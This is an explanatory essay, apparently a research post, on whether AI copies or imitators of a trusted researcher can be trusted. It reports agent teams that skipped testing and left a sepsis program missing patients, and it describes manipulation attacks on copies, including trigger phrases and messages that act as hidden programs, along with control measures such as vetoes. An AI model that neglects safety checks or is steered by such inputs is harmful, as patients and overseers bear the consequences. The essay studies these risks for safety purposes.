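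Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research will be more correlated than human research because the agents share weights, training and data, though they don't measure how much more. The argument is stronger for copies of one person, which also share an entire education and career. Some of their other worries apply less to a perfect copy. They expect AI agents to make alien mistakes that human reviewers don't recognise, and they expect training for human approval to leave mainly the errors that reviewers miss. A perfect copy makes the same mistakes as the original researcher, and colleagues who have argued with her for years may know where to look for them, but they can help only if the laboratory still asks them.

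### When each copy leaves it to the others

A group of copies can also do worse than one copy working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to build a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on cost, and no program could meet both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, split the work.

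With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the two weakest. The gap also varied by task, and Mythos Preview had the smallest one, 3 points, when recommending news articles without spreading misinformation.

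Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the average gap from 24 points to about 4. The evidence for this explanation was much weaker on the news task. They tested only teams in which every agent used the same model, so the results don't show whether a mixed team would have done better.

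The same model working alone often saw the danger and acted on it, so this failure is different from a shared blind spot. In the team, it had only one part of the program to write and treated the rest as somebody else's job. A perfect copy would do the same if the researcher would. Psychologists have long studied this tendency in people, who may fail to help in an emergency when others are present.

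A group of different people has a fair chance of including somebody who will speak up however many colleagues are around. Suppose one person in five would do so. Nine randomly chosen people would include at least one 87% of the time, but nine copies of a randomly chosen person would do so only 20% of the time. If a laboratory copied someone with a record of speaking up in groups, all nine copies would speak up, which is better than it could expect from ordinary hiring.

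An institution can also change the situation the copies work in. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, having agents review each other's work didn't reliably close the gap between teams and single agents, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system and put one coder in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's work. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams' results back into the range of a single agent. An institution could give one copy of the researcher the same job, and that copy would probably take it as seriously as she would, but it would still overlook any danger she would overlook.

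## Can a system built from copies be more trustworthy than the person?

A copy that always does what the researcher would do can't be more trustworthy than she is in the same job. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey of the field, similarly notes that designers don't generally intend imitators to outperform the experts they learn from. But institutions often do better than any of their members. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of commercial aviation, which has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Pilots make mistakes far more often than that, but other people, procedures and machines catch nearly all of them.

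A single exact copy can be no more trustworthy than the person, but its makers can try to build a more trustworthy system by combining copies or by training a model to differ from her.

### Splitting up the question

Christiano's security amplification is meant to defend against messages that would manipulate every copy in the same way, which voting among the copies can't do. He measures an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the agent behave badly. He planned to split each question into pieces so small that no copy would see enough of the question to be manipulated.

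Suppose a stranger sends the laboratory a long message containing a brilliant but false argument for publishing its secrets. The first copy learns only that a message [x] has arrived and that the laboratory needs a reply, so it asks a second copy what kind of message [x] is. The second copy splits [x] among other copies, which split their parts further, until some copies each see a single word and answer questions about its meaning. Other copies work out how the words fit together, or whether one claim follows from two others. The first copy builds its reply from their answers.

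Christiano tried this on several imaginary weaknesses. In one, a certain phrase makes the person misbehave whenever she reads it or even thinks of it. Since each word goes to a different copy, no copy reads the whole phrase. The attacker would have to get the copies to come up with it, and the copies can make that harder by varying their wording at random. To guard against a misleading argument, some copies check the steps, and others look at the list of steps and ask whether it should have convinced anyone. If one of her intuitions is unreliable, the group can ask about many variations of the case and treat her reaction as only one piece of evidence.

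He couldn't rule out an argument that would convince the copies checking the steps, the copies checking their checks, and so on at every level. Splitting wouldn't protect against it. But he wasn't sure such an argument would be a trick, because surviving that much scrutiny is a fairly good sign that an argument is sound.

### How complex is an attack?

The plan works only if splitting a question makes it safer, and Christiano suggested a way to measure this. He imagined picking questions at random, with no ill intent, using a mixture of strategies. Sometimes he would type random characters, and sometimes he would ask about an event in his life. Half the time he would pick some other question at random and then choose one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. If P(Q) is the probability that this process produces question Q, the complexity of Q is

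k(Q) = −log P(Q).

With logarithms to base 10, a question that turns up once in a hundred million draws has a complexity of 8.

Some questions are too simple to split further. Christiano needs every other question to split into strictly simpler ones, and he needs the simplest successful attack on a single copy to be more complex than any question that can't be split. The copies can then keep splitting a dangerous question until every piece is simpler than that attack. Manipulating the group therefore takes a more complex attack than manipulating one copy. Christiano hoped to build groups out of groups until the simplest attack was too complex for anyone to find.

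It isn't obvious that the pieces will be simpler. "When did [a] happen?" is a piece of "Was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", but also of "Was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" Call the smaller question Q′ and the larger ones that lead to it Q₁, Q₂ and so on. If each larger question splits into N pieces, then

P(Q′) ≥ (P(Q₁) + P(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

where the 2 is there because Christiano uses this strategy half the time. Suppose N is 16 and each larger question has a probability of one in a billion. If a hundred of them lead to the same smaller question, its probability is at least 100/32, or about three, in a billion, so it is simpler than any of them. If only ten lead to it, the formula no longer guarantees this. Splitting therefore works best when the pieces are so generic that a copy that sees one can't guess where it came from. Christiano was sure that someone would find a better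 definition of complexity, but he thought this one showed how the argument could go.

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a thoughtful, well-briefed person. He felt unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰, and didn't know where in between the attacks would start. The lower figure is feasible to test. One person writing a question every 30 seconds during working hours produces more than 200,000 a year, and ten people produce over two million. Christiano guessed that people looking for attacks would find them at least ten to a thousand times as often as random sampling would. But testing 10³⁰ questions at two million a year would take about 5 × 10²³ years.

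A copy that can handle only 10⁸ different questions has a very narrow view of the world, because 10⁸ is just the number of two-word phrases that a 10,000-word vocabulary allows.

### What splitting costs

Some abilities are lost when a task is split among copies. Wei Dai's example was translation. A bilingual researcher translates a French sentence by looking at all of it, and she can't fully explain how she does it. Copies that each see only a fragment would translate it badly, and if the fragments were small enough, the group could only recommend a dictionary. Christiano accepted such losses, but hoped the group could still do any reasoning it needed through enough simple steps and learn to use outside help, such as human translators, safely.

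As evidence, he described a game in which two debaters argue about a picture the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, then defends this by claiming that two lines meet at an angle, and the claims get narrower until the judge has to look at only a single pixel. After three rounds, he believed an honest debater could win quite easily. But he later added a note to his original proposal saying that splitting questions in this way clearly couldn't work on its own, although he still found the general approach plausible.

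He also worried that a group might misbehave even if all its members behaved well. For example, one copy might ask what the user wants and get back a description of the user's values, and another might ask which action would be best according to that description. Both questions are sensible, but together they lead the group to pursue a possibly mistaken description as effectively as it can, a classic way for an AI system to go wrong. Ideas that spread easily from copy to copy might also come to dominate the group's work, whether or not they serve its purpose. A critic pointed out that very simple steps can add up to any computation, so an attacker's message could amount to a program that the copies carry out without any of them seeing what it does.

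A more modest kind of splitting would help with motivated reasoning. The researcher who excluded three of her method's six failures knew which tests had failed. Her laboratory could give each of 20 copies one test with the result removed and ask whether the test was sound. The copies would check the successes as strictly as the failures. Scientists have long used this technique, which they call blinding. She has probably reviewed other people's tests, so the copies would be doing familiar work.

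### Beating the people it learned from

A model can also outperform the people it imitates by leaving out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained one model on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1000, and another on games between players rated no higher than 1300. Both models played at a level of roughly 1500.

They didn't manage this by imitating faithfully. If a model learns equally from k people and reproduces the mixture exactly, its expected score is the average of theirs:

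score of model = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score_k) / k.

An average can't be higher than the best score in it, and with only one person, the average is that person's score. Zhang and colleagues exceeded this limit by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely moves. Near zero, the model almost always plays the most likely one. Weak players blunder in many different ways but often find the same good moves, so the most likely move is usually better than a typical player's choice. Lowering the temperature therefore works much like a vote among the players. This raised the model's estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, with large gains in a few positions.

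A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than those players. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in its training games. They suggested that a player rated 1000 is like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. A laboratory would want to copy an expert, so it might gain less from this method than the first two models' results suggest.

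Zhang and colleagues prove that a low-temperature imitation of even a single expert beats the expert if the expert's errors are completely random. But lowering the temperature, like taking a large vote among copies of the researcher, eliminates rare misconduct and makes common misconduct universal. Most people report a private coin toss honestly, so a low-temperature model of them probably would too. If most researchers take a particular improper shortcut, a low-temperature model of researchers would always take it.

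In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for ways a model could outperform the people it learns from, even when they make the same mistakes. They taught language models facts about an invented world from the writings of simulated experts. When 100 experts each got only 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Averaging the experts' answers fails if they share a misconception, but the model can still learn from those who know the subject, as long as experts write mostly about what they know. With enough such experts, the model got nearly everything right even when each knew only 1% of the facts. Combining two experts' knowledge to answer a question neither could answer was harder. The model got 34% of these questions right, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and over 60% when it wrote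 out the intermediate step.

These experiments measure skill and knowledge. Their results depend on people speaking mostly about what they do well, which may not hold for honesty. For example, people who ignore a blackmailer and call the police leave no reply to imitate, so a model trained on replies would learn mainly from people who handled the threat worse. A laboratory might do better to copy one exceptionally honest person than to train on a crowd. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) notes that a model can beat the combined judgment of its supervisors and still be worse than the best of them.

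*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) suggests, in a theoretical result, that an imitator can be better when it copies less exactly. A simple student network trained by an imperfect teacher first learns what the teacher gets right. If training stops then, the student's error is close to the square of the teacher's, so a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01. If training continues, the student also learns the teacher's random errors.

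### Leaving the argument behind

With any of these improvements, the researcher's good record no longer applies directly to the copy. The equivalence argument holds only if the copy has the same probabilities as the researcher and the world treats it as it treated her. Running the copy at a low temperature changes its probabilities. A copy that sees only the seventh word of a message still has her probabilities, but she has never had to work like that. In both cases, the institution needs new evidence that the copy can be trusted.

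Changing one habit can change another. In one experiment in *ErrOPD* (2026), a student language model often ran past the end of a list, and its teacher showed it where to stop. On rare occasions, the teacher itself stopped one item too early, which the student had never done. Training fixed the student's overruns but also taught it to stop early. A teacher without that fault fixed the overruns just as completely and passed on nothing bad. Side effects aren't inevitable, but someone who retrained the researcher's copy to resist flattery would have to check whether it was still honest about its results.

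This is a good objection to expecting an improved copy to inherit the researcher's reputation, but a weaker one to making the improvements, because an exact copy in a new job also needs new evidence. Her record is little evidence of how she would behave under constant manipulation, without supervision, or after learning that she was a copy. An institution that has to run extensive tests anyway may as well run them on the better system.

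Some improvements need much less new evidence than others. One of the cheapest is a veto. If a second party can only block what the copy tries to do, then

P(the copy attempts harm and nobody blocks it) ≤ P(the copy attempts harm).

This is true even if the second party is incompetent or shares all the copy's weaknesses, so what the institution knows about the copy still gives an upper limit on the risk. There are two exceptions. The copy might grow careless because it relies on the second party to catch mistakes, and a veto can do harm if it blocks something like a warning about a dangerous system.

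Starting every session with a rested copy also keeps the researcher's track record relevant, because she has often been rested and her colleagues know how she works then. The same is true of blinded reviews. Voting makes her record a little less informative. For a single decision, the makers can work out the group's error rate from the copies' own, but over a long project each copy would see a history of decisions made by vote, which could go a year without a slip. The researcher has never worked that long without one, and nobody knows whether it would make her overconfident. An institution that wants a mixture of people could copy a team that has worked together for years, since that team would at least have a record of its own.

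Full security amplification and retraining have the greatest drawbacks. If the copies are allowed to see only 10⁸ different questions, their makers could write all the answers in a table and do without the copies. The group's safety would then depend on the people who designed the rules for splitting questions and combining answers, and hardly at all on the researcher's twenty years of good conduct.

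For systems like that, nothing can replace a track record of the whole system, which can take a long time to build. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* notes that aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled about a hundredfold. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 48 million flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that such accidents happen less than once in 16 million flights. Makers can test software much faster, provided they can invent realistic attacks and temptations.

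### Is human level enough?

Some researchers think that AI doesn't have to be much more trustworthy than people, because people only need its help with the next step. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith sets the goal of building AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research (research on making AI do what people intend) at least as well as the top human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term from the researcher Jan Leike. He argues that building it is no harder than building a safe superintelligence, and that having it would make the rest of the work go much faster.

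An alignment MVP doesn't have to work unsupervised. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the further step at which people stop playing any meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good, and he doesn't think that having an alignment MVP implies hand-off. He also accepts that research at the level of top experts might not be enough to solve the problem, or that developers might not allow enough time for it. He discusses emulating human brains as an alternative, since this might provide human values by default. He supports cautious work on this but worries it would take too long.

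Josh Clymer relies more directly on the equivalence argument in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). He argues that it is acceptable for AI agents to flatter people a little or have some biases, as long as they are no worse than the humans they would replace. As a baseline, he suggests training agents to predict what the brightest people of every ideological persuasion would do, then letting them research and debate for a long time. He writes that if the simulations are faithful, trusting them is by definition at least as good as trusting people.

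"By definition" is too strong. Real experts on a panel go home at night, talk to outsiders and have reputations to protect. Simulated experts who debate among themselves for the equivalent of many months have none of this, so they may not reach the same conclusions as the real panel.

A commenter doubted that a group of agents with unclear goals would keep each other on course. Clymer replied that human society tends to improve despite its conflicting goals, because governments deal with corrupt companies and new agencies deal with failures of government. This may justify optimism about society, but it depends on external checks that somebody would have to rebuild for the agents. The commenter answered that most groups of people who set out to solve alignment would eventually decide to do something else. People do change their goals, and he cited his father, who gave up being a monk to become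 a hippy. He also expected AI systems to drift in much stranger ways than people, which is a serious worry about real imitators but not about perfect copies.

Wei Dai thinks human level is the wrong standard. He argues that AI designers shouldn't start by assuming that humans are safe, and that AI is a chance to correct human failings. It might do this by helping people reflect on their values, or by taking over power from people if designers can make it safer than people are. One of his proposals is a system built from copies, in which a group of emulated people would live in a familiar and supportive virtual world, out of reach of manipulators. An AI would ultimately aim at whatever they would want after long reflection. Emulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from ordinary people, and could stop relying on those people if they became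 corrupted.

Another commenter thought reflection was more dangerous than instinct, since a grand theory might persuade someone to kill a whole class of people to bring about a golden age, even when he instinctively felt it was wrong. Dai, who thought the two should check each other, answered that instincts come from a narrow range of experience. He asked whether it would be acceptable to switch off a computer game in which creatures that seemed sentient had accidentally evolved, a situation nobody has experience with. A researcher in the same discussion doubted that anyone could build an AI system that outdid thousands of years of moral philosophy, and preferred to train its human supervisors well. Dai replied that so much power might corrupt the supervisors.

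*The moral blind spot in AI governance* supports Dai with a different argument, warning that aligning AI with present values could make society's moral blind spots permanent. A perfect copy of a widely respected man from 1750 might have seen nothing wrong with slavery, and a group of such copies could have stayed in charge for centuries.

Much of this dispute is about how long the arrangement is meant to last. Suppose a system with human-level trustworthiness has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster each year. Over a five-year research project the risk is about 0.5%, which may be much lower than the risk of going without its help. Over a thousand years in charge, it is about 63%. Carlsmith and Clymer mainly want help through a dangerous period, while Dai is thinking about what human values will be like afterward. Dai argues that this concern can't wait, because even well-meaning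 AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up. That is a reason to limit what people do with the research, but it doesn't show that copies are too unreliable to carry it out. Human-level trustworthiness seems good enough for temporary work that other people can supervise and reverse, but not for permanent authority.

### A copy, a supervised person or another kind of AI

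In practice, an institution would compare the copy with the available alternatives, including the researcher herself, working under supervision. She has a long record in exactly those conditions, and a court can punish her. She is slow and there is only one of her, but that hardly matters for a few sensitive decisions, such as the final approval of a new system. The institution therefore has little reason to give those decisions to a copy.

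The other alternative is AI that isn't built to imitate a particular person. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), argues that such systems could be safe even with quite alien motives. They would have to follow instructions and reliably refuse to deceive people, escape or seize power in the situations they actually meet. He compares them to image classifiers, which make mistakes no human would make but can still be reliable enough to use. Such a system might have no family for anyone to threaten. If its makers found a weakness, they could try to train it away without having to preserve a resemblance to anyone.

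The disadvantage of alien motives is that they make the system harder to predict in new situations. Carlsmith is more hopeful than many pessimists, but he thinks relying on such motives in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. A perfect copy is easier to predict because people have long experience of how human beings go wrong. Cohen and Hutter's argument that an imitator would be very unlikely to wipe out humanity also has no equivalent for a system that doesn't imitate people.

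How much this helps depends on the work. Carlsmith distinguishes research that others can check by experiment or mathematical proof from conceptual research, which they can check mostly by thinking about it. When a laboratory can check the result, it doesn't need to know much about the character of whoever produced it, and another kind of AI may do just as well. In conceptual research, the laboratory has to take some judgments on trust, so knowing the person who makes them would be valuable. But motivated reasoning is also hardest to detect there, so the laboratory would be wise to ask copies of several people who disagree.
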